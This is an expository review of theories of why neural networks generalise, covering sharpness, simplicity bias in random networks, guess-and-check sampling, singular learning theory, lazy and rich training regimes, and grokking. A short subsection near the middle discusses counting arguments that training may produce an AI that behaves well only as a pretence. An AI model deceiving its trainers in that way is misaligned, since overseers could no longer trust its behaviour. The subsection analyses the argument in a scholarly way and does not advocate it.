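The usual argument for flat minima is that the loss on new data resembles a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and a small shift matters less in a wide valley than in a narrow one. However, rescaling a ReLU network's layers can change the curvature of its loss without changing its predictions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proved that such rescaling can make almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp. Measuring the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't help, because it is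 infinite for every such minimum.

Sharpness could still correlate with test error among networks people actually train, since ordinary training may never reach the extreme rescalings. Jiang and colleagues had found that sharpness-based measures did best overall in small convolutional networks.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, looked for such a correlation with adaptive sharpness, which is measured by changing each weight in proportion to its size. In the two-weight network, raising both weights by 1% raises the prediction by about 2% at every perfect fit, so these solutions all have the same adaptive sharpness.

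The correlation between sharpness and test error mostly disappeared in larger, more modern networks. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, it was close to zero or negative. CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, was adapted to ImageNet in 72 different ways, and the flatter versions did worse on unusual images such as sketches. Fifty copies of the language model BERT, adapted to the same task with different random seeds, had errors between 45% and 95% on one difficult test set, but sharpness was almost unrelated to these errors.

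The researchers then trained 200 ResNets on CIFAR-10 under controlled conditions. Sharpness predicted test error well among networks trained with the same data augmentation, but not across all 200. It was more consistently related to the learning rate, with larger rates leading to flatter solutions. The learning rate may therefore explain the conflicting results. A large learning rate often helps a ResNet trained from scratch, but it can damage the useful features of a pretrained model such as CLIP. Sharpness would then correlate with test error in opposite directions in the two settings, even if sharpness itself had no effect on test error.

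Different definitions of sharpness can also favour different solutions. For a diagonal linear network with suitably normalised inputs, Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that one version of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients and another equals the largest absolute coefficient. The coefficients $(0,1)$ are flatter than $(0.4,\,0.8)$ by the sum but sharper by the maximum. The sum suits problems where few features matter and the maximum suits problems where many do, so the right measure depends on the data. Nobody knows which one suits natural images or text.

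Some evidence suggests that flatter solutions predict better. In one standard setting, Damian and colleagues found that models trained with full-batch gradient descent predicted better when the step size was larger, and training methods that deliberately reduce sharpness often improve test accuracy. But *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) describes cases in two-layer ReLU networks where some of the flattest solutions predict badly, yet these methods still find solutions that predict well, so something other than low sharpness must explain their success in those cases.

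## Experiments that find networks without gradient descent

The step size, initial weights and optimiser all influence which solution training reaches, but the architecture may favour some solutions before training starts. To separate these influences, researchers have searched without gradients for networks that fit the training data, and compared their predictions with those of trained networks. The architecture has a large influence, but networks trained by gradient descent still did better in most direct comparisons.

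### Random weights usually give simple functions

Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured how unevenly the settings are spread over functions. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The inputs have $2^7=128$ combinations, and a function assigns an output to each, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion sets of weights at random and counted how often each function came up.

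If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, the $r$-th most common function had a frequency close to

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{(128\ln2)\,r}.$$

By this formula, about 1.1% of all random networks compute the most common function. If the formula is extended to every possible function, the frequencies span about 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can confirm only about the first ten.

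The common functions were simple in the sense of having short descriptions. "128 zeros" describes one list completely, while a list without any pattern has to be written out in full. The Kolmogorov complexity of a list is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Since no algorithm can compute this length in general, Valle Pérez and colleagues used an estimate $\tilde K$ based on data compression. A result from information theory then limits the frequency of a function $f$:

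$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. The limit would also hold if all functions were equally rare, so it took the measurements to show that the preference for simple ones exists. A four-layer convolutional network with random weights showed a similar pattern on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The more probable a labelling was, the fewer images lay close to a boundary between classes, which is the measure of complexity that Arpit and colleagues had used.

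### Activation functions and weight scale

Not all neural networks have a preference for simplicity. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) deliberately weakened it. They used the same seven inputs and drew 100 million sets of random weights for a network with ten layers of 40 units. The units applied tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at $-1$ and 1. Complex functions became more common as the standard deviation of the weights increased from 1 to 8. With ReLU units the scale made hardly any difference, partly because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without bias terms by a positive number never changes a yes-or-no answer.

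They then trained tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing on the test half. Networks with small initial weights predicted simple targets well and networks with large initial weights did much worse, but both failed on very complex targets.

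The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$, so there are about a million times as many at $K=40$ as at $K=20$. With small weights, the frequency of each function falls with $K$ at about the same rate. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about as likely to be simple as complex. With large weights, the simplest functions are still about $10^{25}$ times as frequent as the average function, but there are so many complex functions that random weights nearly always produce one.

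In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded some limit. As they raised the limit above the target's complexity, a learner with no preference among functions made more and more mistakes, while the error of the network with small weights hardly changed. The network thus has the kind of soft preference for simple functions that Wilson described.

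Training also started from these random weights, and in diagonal linear networks the scale of the initial weights changes what gradient descent finds. Comparing small and large weights therefore does not isolate the effect of the architecture. Stronger evidence comes from Mingard and colleagues, who used how often functions appear in untrained networks, and how well they fit the data, to predict quite accurately which functions training would reach, without modelling the path of training.

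*Neural Redshift* (2024) examines other architectures and finds that each, with random weights, tends to produce functions of a characteristic complexity. This complexity is often low, but it depends on components such as ReLU units. An engineer could build networks that favour complex functions, but they would presumably predict badly on most images and text.

### Training compared with Bayesian sampling

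A preference in untrained networks matters only if it persists after training. One could check this by drawing weights at random, discarding every network that misclassifies a training example, and comparing the remaining networks with trained ones. This is a form of Bayesian inference, with the distribution of random weights as the prior and the distribution of the remaining networks as the posterior.

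Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made this comparison for a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, trained on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones. Random guessing would label all 10,000 correctly with a probability of $2^{-10{,}000}$, so drawing random weights until some fit the data was infeasible. They instead used a Gaussian process, which exactly describes the outputs of random networks with infinitely wide layers. They sampled it a million times, trained the real network a million times from different starting points, and compared the answers on 100 test digits.

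The trained networks had an average error of 1.88%, and the samples from the Gaussian process had 1.61%. Of the $2^{100}$ possible patterns of answers on the test digits, 913 appeared in both sets, and these accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimisers and with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and weaker agreement with a network that classified film reviews. They concluded that the architecture is the main source of the inductive bias and that the optimiser only adjusts it.

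The agreement is less remarkable than it seems given the $2^{100}$ possible patterns. Both methods misclassified only one or two of the 100 digits on average. Mingard and colleagues also found that each digit had its own chance of being misclassified, roughly independent of the others, so about a hundred numbers determine the frequencies of all the patterns. The two methods may share little more than which digits they tend to misclassify. The infinite width is another weakness. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2020 study that sampled networks of finite width and found larger differences from ordinary training.

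Where training does resemble random sampling, theorists can turn the share $p$ of random networks that fit the training set into a guarantee. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a PAC-Bayes bound for this. If $\varepsilon$ is the average true error of the random networks that fit all $n$ examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac1p+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{n-1}.$$

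If one random network in a million fits 1,000 binary labels, the networks that fit have an average error of at most 2.4% on new data, with 95% confidence. If the labels are random and only one network in $2^{1000}$ fits them, the limit is 51%, close to the 50% error that is the best possible on random labels. The bound applies to gradient descent only to the extent that gradient descent finds the same functions as random sampling.

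### Guess and check

When there are very few training examples, one can find real networks that fit them by sampling weights at random. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this with LeNet, a small convolutional network with somewhat more than 10,000 weights. They drew every weight uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and repeated this until the network classified all the training images correctly. The training sets contained 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. LeNet is flexible enough to fit such a set and misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the sampled networks predicted about as well as trained ones with a similar loss.

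Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain why networks found without gradient descent can still predict well. It holds that, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that predict well occupy far more volume than those that predict badly, so almost any search that reaches a perfect fit would find a network that predicts well. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* had earlier reported results consistent with this idea, using eleven gradient-based methods and two others to train a VGG network that predicted far better than a linear model in every case. However, those methods search step by step from a starting point, so the results do not measure volume.

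The finding by Chiang and colleagues depends heavily on comparing networks with a similar loss. They compared networks only within narrow bands of loss, after normalising the weights, and acknowledged that gradient descent would look much better without this grouping. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the experiment in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, using 2,000 LeNets for each method and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7.

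| How the network was found | Average test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random weights that fit | 82.8 |
| Gradient descent from the large initial weights of the 2023 study | 83.6 |
| Gradient descent from standard initial weights | 96.3 |

Large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients then nearly vanish and training stops early. The 2023 study had therefore compared random networks with poorly trained ones. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from random networks that already fitted the data, and nearly all of them improved. This implies that solutions as good as those of gradient descent must be a small fraction of all perfect fits.

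Much of the accuracy above chance still came from the architecture. Guessing gives about 50% on two classes, so random weights that fit 16 images gained about 33 points, and gradient descent added another 13 or 14. These figures come from one easy pair of digits, and the proportions may be quite different in other settings.

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Wider networks predicted better when trained by gradient descent, but random networks that fitted the data predicted about equally well at every width, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Adding layers made random networks predict worse, and trained networks either did no better or also got worse. Peleg and Hein attribute this effect of depth to the architecture and expect it to change with more data.

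They could not test that expectation, because the number of attempts that guess and check needs grows exponentially with the number of examples. On average, coin tosses match 16 binary labels once in 65,536 attempts, 32 labels once in about four billion, and 100 labels once in about $10^{30}$. Random networks need fewer attempts when the right answer is simple, but the number still grows exponentially.

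### Width, depth and more data

Theorems can cover cases that cannot be sampled. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied how to recover a low-rank matrix, written as a product of factors, from a few measurements. They proved that guess and check, which draws random factors until their product fits the measurements, gets worse as the factors get wider. In the limit of infinite width, the resulting product is no better on the rest of the matrix than one drawn without looking at the data. By contrast, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small weights recovers the matrix well in a case with two factors.

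This happens because each entry of a very wide random product is a sum of many small random terms, and the entries become independent of one another, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. This can be consistent with the Gaussian-process results for images. A wide random network gives similar outputs for similar photographs, so what it fits on one carries over to others. The matrix corresponds to a network whose inputs are all perpendicular to one another, so there is no such similarity to use.

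Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions much more than others. If each factor stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as another, the ratio after twenty factors would be over 3,000. A deep random product is therefore close to rank one. When the true matrix also has rank one, the chance that guess and check fails shrinks in proportion to one over the depth. In experiments with five-by-five matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check improved with depth and worsened with width, as predicted. But the theorem on depth assumes linear layers and a rank-one target, which matches the bias of deep random products towards rank one. Depth hurt performance in the image experiments of Peleg and Hein, where nothing ensured such a match.

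*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provided further evidence for the volume hypothesis, using methods from molecular simulation. It treated the weights of networks with up to a million parameters as the positions of particles, to estimate how much of weight space yields each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, typical networks often predicted at least as well as carefully trained ones. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it vanished when the network was wide enough.

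In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the two sides disagreed because Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues had used many more. They tested 30, 300 and 600 examples from ten classes, on networks with 75,958 to 151,862 parameters, each either $-1$ or 1. Their algorithm moves randomly through the possible weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a tally for every combination of training and test accuracy. It tends to avoid combinations with a high tally, which drives it towards rare ones such as a perfect fit. Once the visits have evened out, the tallies show how many networks belong to each combination. The table gives the results for the smallest network, where "random" means the most common test accuracy among all perfect fits.

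| Data | Training examples | Random (%) | Gradient descent (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

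Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as data grow, which would reconcile the earlier studies. The difference in accuracy does shrink in percentage points, except for a deeper network on MNIST, where it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. But some shrinkage is inevitable when both accuracies approach 100%. On MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many mistakes as trained ones with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the relative advantage grew. Only the results for clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) clearly support the conclusion on both measures.

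The slowest run took 645 hours, almost four weeks, for 600 small images. Nobody can yet run the same experiment on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, let alone on a language model. Networks with two-valued weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives a way to calculate how quickly the volume of weights with loss below a given threshold shrinks as that threshold is lowered.

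Take a model with a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$. The loss is below 0.0001 as long as $w$ lies within 0.01 of zero. If the loss is $w^4$, the weight can be up to 0.1 away. With a limit of 0.00000001, the distances become 0.0001 and 0.01, so the first region has shrunk a hundredfold and the other only tenfold. For a model with any number of weights, the volume of settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum behaves for small $\epsilon$ like

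$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\log\frac1\epsilon\Big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the multiplicity $m$ makes a smaller correction. The coefficient is 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$. A model with $d$ weights that the data determine separately has $\lambda=d/2$. Weights that the data do not determine lower this value, so $\lambda$ acts as an effective parameter count in which each ordinary parameter counts as one half.

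The two-weight network that predicts $uv$ for a label of 1 fits perfectly along the whole curve $uv=1$, so its coefficient is 1/2 rather than 1. The coefficient is the same at $(1,1)$ as at the much sharper solution $(5,\,0.2)$. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a proof that smooth changes of coordinates never alter the coefficient, so the rescaling objection to flatness does not apply to it.

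If the label is 0, the network fits perfectly along the lines $u=0$ and $v=0$, which cross at the origin. The coefficient is again 1/2, but the multiplicity is 2. With both weights between $-1$ and 1, about 5.6% of settings give a loss $(uv)^2$ below 0.0001, compared with 0.008% for the loss $u^2+v^2$. Statisticians call models with such curves and crossings singular, and the usual statistical formulas don't hold for them.

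Bayesian inference gives each setting $w$ a weight of $\varphi(w)e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $\varphi$ is the prior and $L_n$ the average loss on $n$ examples, measured as a negative log-probability. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the total weight. Watanabe proved that, under certain regularity conditions and for large $n$,

$$F_n=-\log\int\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw=nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1),$$

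where $w_0$ is the best setting and the last term stays bounded in probability. Roughly speaking, only settings within about $1/n$ of the best loss keep much weight. Their volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$, and minus its logarithm is $\lambda\log n$. In an ordinary statistical model each parameter costs $\tfrac12\log n$. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, the learning coefficient replaces $d/2$ in this penalty.

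The same formula can compare regions around different solutions, and the region with the lower free energy has more posterior probability. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 100. Ignoring the smaller terms, their free energies with 10,000 examples are about 1,192 and 1,921, so the posterior favours the simpler but less accurate solution. Above roughly 104,000 examples, it favours the more accurate one. If the losses are equal, the posterior favours the solution with the lower coefficient at every sample size, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection.

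Mathematicians know the exact learning coefficients of some models, including deep linear networks. For other networks, researchers estimate a local coefficient: they let the weights move randomly near a trained solution and record how much the loss rises. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) warns that, without known values for comparison, it is hard to tell whether this random movement has run long enough, and resource-intensive to tune it.

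Researchers have nevertheless applied such estimates to language models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites work that used a refined version to track how attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, specialised during training. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes that a computer can repeat these measurements for every component and stage of training, but that a change in the coefficient does not show which computation changed. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses a related method to estimate the volume of weights around a trained network that give nearly the same behaviour. This volume shrank as language models trained and was smaller around overfitted networks.

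The main objection is that the theory describes Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner weighs every region of weight space, whereas gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and may never come near the largest region. In the diagonal linear network, the solution gradient descent finds depends on the size of the initial weights, which has no effect on the volumes. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry also predicts what gradient descent selects. Peleg and Hein's experiment shows that sampling and training can give considerably different results, at least with 16 examples.

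### Counting arguments about deceptive AI

Some people who worry about AI risk argue that training will probably produce a deceptive AI, because many more possible goals would lead an AI to behave well in training as a pretence than sincerely. The experiments with seven inputs show why a plain count is a poor guide. Almost all functions that fit half of the input combinations are useless on the other half, yet trained networks often predict it well. A sound argument would have to weight each possibility by how often training produces it. These experiments, most of which used small classifiers, did not measure that for goals or deception, so they weaken the counting argument without showing that deception is unlikely.

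## Mathematical models of how networks learn features

Comparing trained networks with randomly sampled ones can show what training adds, but not how a network's representations change during training. Theorists simplify the network to calculate those changes. Making it linear in its weights gives an exact theory, but one in which the representations never change. They do change in networks that are linear in their inputs, but these networks can compute only linear functions. Most solved models without either simplification have a single hidden layer.

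### Networks that are linear in their weights

When training moves the weights only a little from their initial values $\theta_0$, the output is approximately

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This is linear regression with the derivatives $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ as fixed features. These can be complicated functions of $x$, so the model can still fit curved data. Multiplying the features of two inputs gives the neural tangent kernel,

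$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

With squared loss and very small steps, the errors $r$ on the training examples obey $dr/dt=-Kr$, where the matrix $K$ holds the kernel's value for every pair of training examples. The part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$. After one unit of time, a part with eigenvalue 10 has almost vanished, while about 90% of a part with eigenvalue 0.1 remains. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the training loss goes to zero for any labels, including random ones. The smallest eigenvalue limits how fast the loss falls, as *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) explains.

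Very wide networks follow this approximation because each weight needs to move only slightly. Suppose a network has $N$ hidden units and divides the sum of their contributions by $\sqrt N$. If every unit's weights move by about $1/\sqrt N$ in a helpful direction, each unit changes the output by about $1/N$, and together they change it by about 1. With a million units, a movement of a thousandth per unit is enough. Movements this small hardly change the derivatives. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proves that the kernel stays constant throughout training when the width is infinite.

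For the same reason, the theory leaves out feature learning. The hidden activations keep their random initial values, and training only finds a good combination of features that the architecture and initial weights have already fixed. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can accurately predict the test error of such linearised networks, but that the theory often overestimates how much data real networks need. They also mention recent evidence that fine-tuning language models comes close to this linear regime. That would make sense if pretraining had already produced most of the features the new task needs.

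### Output scale and the rich regime

Multiplying a network's output by a large number $\alpha$, like making the network wide, keeps it close to its starting point. Take a model with one weight, $f=\alpha(w^2-1)$, which starts at $w=1$ and has to output 1. It does so when $w=\sqrt{1+1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha=30$, the weight moves only to 1.017, and the kernel, which is proportional to $w^2$, grows by 3%. With $\alpha=0.1$, the weight moves to 3.3, and the kernel becomes eleven times as large. A large output scale thus leads to the lazy regime and a small one to the rich regime.

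Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 200 ReLU units trained to match a network of three. At $\alpha=0.1$, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions used by the smaller network. At $\alpha=30$, they barely moved, although the loss still fell. The size of the initial weights has a similar effect, as in the diagonal linear networks that Woodworth and colleagues studied.

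An infinitely wide network can also learn features. Huang and Deng explain that, for networks with one hidden layer, this happens when the output is divided by $N$ instead of $\sqrt N$ and the learning rate is adjusted to match. Each unit then contributes so little that its weights must change by an amount that does not shrink with width. Theorists can no longer use a fixed kernel, but they can follow the distribution of weights across the units instead of tracking each unit.

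Maximal update parameterisation, or µP, extends this idea to deep networks. It specifies how the initial weights and learning rates should change with width so that features in every layer keep changing by a useful amount. According to Simon and colleagues, the analysis behind µP showed that every scaling under which training neither stalls nor blows up leads to one of two limits, with either frozen or changing features.

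µP helps engineers choose a learning rate before an expensive training run. In an experiment with transformers of different widths trained on WikiText-2, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the usual scaling but stayed nearly constant under µP. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and use the same settings for a much larger one. The theory does not fully explain why this works so well, because it describes networks of infinite width, and transfer is useful only if the best settings stop changing at widths that people can afford to train. Some studies suggest that a few statistics of the network converge quickly as width increases and largely determine the best settings.

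### Learning one component at a time

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the learning dynamics of a network that is linear in its inputs, $y=W_2W_1x$. It assumes that the input variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the correlations between inputs and outputs describe the whole task. These correlations can be split into independent components. If the task is to list the properties of living things, a strong component might separate animals from plants and a weaker one birds from fish.

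Let $s$ be the strength of a component in the data (a singular value of the correlation matrix) and $u$ its strength in the network. If the initial weights are small, aligned with the components and equally large in both layers, each component grows independently. With time measured in suitable units,

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u),\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac1{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0},$$

where $u_0$ is the initial value of $u$ and $t_{1/2}$ is the time at which $u$ reaches half of $s$. Growth is slow at first, because the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's small weights. It then speeds up and finally levels off, which produces an S-curve. From a start of 0.001, a component of strength 4 reaches half its size after 1.04 time units and a component of strength 1 after 3.45. When the stronger one is halfway, the weaker one has reached only 0.8% of its final size.

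Depth causes the separation, as it does in matrix completion. With a single weight matrix that starts near zero, both components would be halfway learned after 0.69 time units. If training of the two-layer network stopped after two time units, the strong component would be complete and the weak one at about 5%, so the product of the two matrices would be close to rank one. Simon and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this preference for low rank helps generalisation by separating strong patterns from weaker noise.

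The same two-layer network can also be lazy. Suppose that, for each component, the weight in one layer starts at 10 and the weight in the other starts at zero. A small change in the weight that starts at zero is then enough to fit the data, and every component approaches its final size at a rate of about 100, regardless of its strength. For a component of strength 4, the kernel changes by only 0.3%. The S-curves therefore depend on small initial weights as well as on depth.

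Saxe and colleagues also simulated linear networks that started from small random weights, and a nonlinear network with tanh units. Both kinds roughly followed the predicted curves on an artificial task with a tree-like structure, though the researchers expected the agreement for nonlinear networks to depend on the task. Simon and colleagues cite four studies in which nonlinear networks learned simpler functions before more complex ones. Arpit and colleagues' finding that image classifiers learn shared patterns before they fit noise is consistent with these results.

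Learning some patterns before others does not prove that a network is learning features, because a lazy network does this too. Its errors shrink fastest along the kernel eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These speeds depend on the kernel, which is set before training uses any labels, whereas in the rich linear network they depend on the strength of each component in the task. A long plateau followed by a sudden drop in the loss is better evidence of the rich regime, since under squared loss each part of a lazy network's error decays exponentially from the start.

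### How many examples feature learning saves

Learning features matters most when the answer depends on only a few hidden directions in a high-dimensional input. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier results for polynomials of degree $k$ in $D$ dimensions. Regression with the neural tangent kernel needs on the order of $D^k$ examples, whereas two-layer networks that learn features can succeed with on the order of $D$.

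Suppose an input has 1,000 coordinates and the target is $\tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$ for an unknown direction $\beta$. A quadratic function of 1,000 variables can have 500,500 second-degree coefficients. The kernel treats all directions alike, so it effectively has to estimate every coefficient. A network that turns its weights towards $\beta$ only has to find the 1,000 coordinates of $\beta$.

These results assume inputs with simple distributions, usually Gaussian. The figure of about $D$ applies to networks that see a fresh example at every step, and constant factors can be large. *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* (2026) explains that learning a hidden direction can reduce to a one-dimensional equation, but the analysis becomes much harder when the network must also learn the function's shape along that direction. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026)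 points out that many proofs alter the early part of training or add a preparatory step. It analyses ordinary training of both layers of a ReLU network from a random start, but only for linear targets.

Parity shows how the advantage can shrink. Each input has $n$ bits, each $1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The learner does not know which bits matter, and for $k\ge2$ no single bit is correlated with the label. There are $\binom nk$ possible targets, all uncorrelated with one another. A fixed kernel with $m$ examples can only combine $m$ fixed functions, so it can capture at most a fraction $m/\binom nk$ of the target, averaged over all targets. With 3 relevant bits out of 100, there are 161,700 possible targets, and the kernel needs at least 80,850 examples to capture half of the target on average.

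A network can do better if it finds the relevant bits, but with random initial weights the gradient contains only a weak signal about them, typically of size $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. Averaging the gradient over $m$ fresh examples leaves a random error of about $m^{-1/2}$, so the network needs roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples to detect the signal, or 10,000 in this case. By this estimate, feature learning reduces the exponent only from $k$ to $k-1$ for parity, whereas it can reduce it from $k$ to 1 for a polynomial along one hidden direction.

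An empirical rule describes where feature learning ends up. Simon and colleagues report that in trained networks the first-layer weights $W_1$ approximately satisfy

$$W_1^\top W_1\;\propto\;\mathbb E_x\big[\nabla_x f(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)^\top\big].$$

This is the neural feature ansatz. The right-hand side measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes of the input in each direction. If a network's output depends only on $\beta\cdot x$, its gradient always points along $\beta$, so the rule implies that the first layer responds to that direction and ignores the others. Simon and colleagues call the rule "heuristic and inexact", but it often predicts the most important directions very accurately, and similar rules hold for deeper layers. Researchers can only partly explain why it works. Both sides of the formula come from the same trained network, so the rule does not predict from the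 data alone which features training will find.

### Grokking

Networks sometimes learn useful features long after they have fitted their training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of operations such as division modulo 97, with each number represented by an arbitrary symbol. A network trained on half of the division table got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking.

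The amount of data strongly affected the delay. In a task about combining permutations, when networks trained on 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. For one operation, $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the networks did not generalise within the allowed steps even with 95% of the table.

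Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer performed addition modulo 113 after grokking. It represented each number as an angle on a circle, added the angles of the two inputs and compared the result with every possible answer. A full turn around the circle makes no difference, just as adding 113 makes no difference in this arithmetic. For a frequency $k$, the score for answer $c$ is proportional to

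$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113},$$

which reaches its maximum when $c$ is the correct answer. With one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as highly, so the network added up five. An answer that is off by eight scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but $-0.99$ at frequency 35. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output damaged the predictions, while removing all the others reduced the loss by 70%.

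Nanda and colleagues then followed these frequencies through training. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its training examples without using the circuit. The circuit formed gradually between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, although training and test loss stayed nearly flat. Test loss then dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. According to Nanda and colleagues, Barak and others proved in 2022 that training on parity similarly amplifies a useful mechanism.

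A network can learn useful features while its training loss barely changes, even when that loss is well above zero. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, the training loss varied by less than 8%, but accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90% in all 20 runs. The hidden layer became useful before the network's own output layer could use it. A separate output layer, fitted to the hidden activations using only the training pairs, reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 steps before the full network did. The optimiser takes steps of fixed length, so the weights can keep moving while the loss is flat. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan proved that the effect can occur from specially constructed initial weights, but their proof does not cover ordinary random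 ones.

### What causes the delay?

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues explain grokking as a late move from the lazy to the rich regime. In their quadratic example, a network with more than $D$ but fewer than $D^2$ examples has enough data to find the hidden direction, but too little for its initial kernel to generalise. If it starts in the lazy regime, it first fits the training data using its initial features and predicts new data badly. Slower changes to its features then let it generalise. With very little data it would never generalise, and with a lot it would do so immediately.

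This account predicts that output scale controls the delay. In the quadratic example, a larger $\alpha$ lengthened the delay, while a small enough $\alpha$ eliminated it. Adjusting the scale also removed the delay in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. *Position* (2025) attributes grokking to poor initialisation, since starting in the rich regime avoids the delay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives a formal analysis in which training converges quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one.

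An older account explains grokking by the size of the weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argue that networks with large weights can fit the training data but generalise badly, and that grokking happens when the weights slowly shrink to a size at which the networks generalise well. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) summarises a related theory, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, and weight decay eventually favours the generalising one because it needs smaller weights to achieve the same loss.

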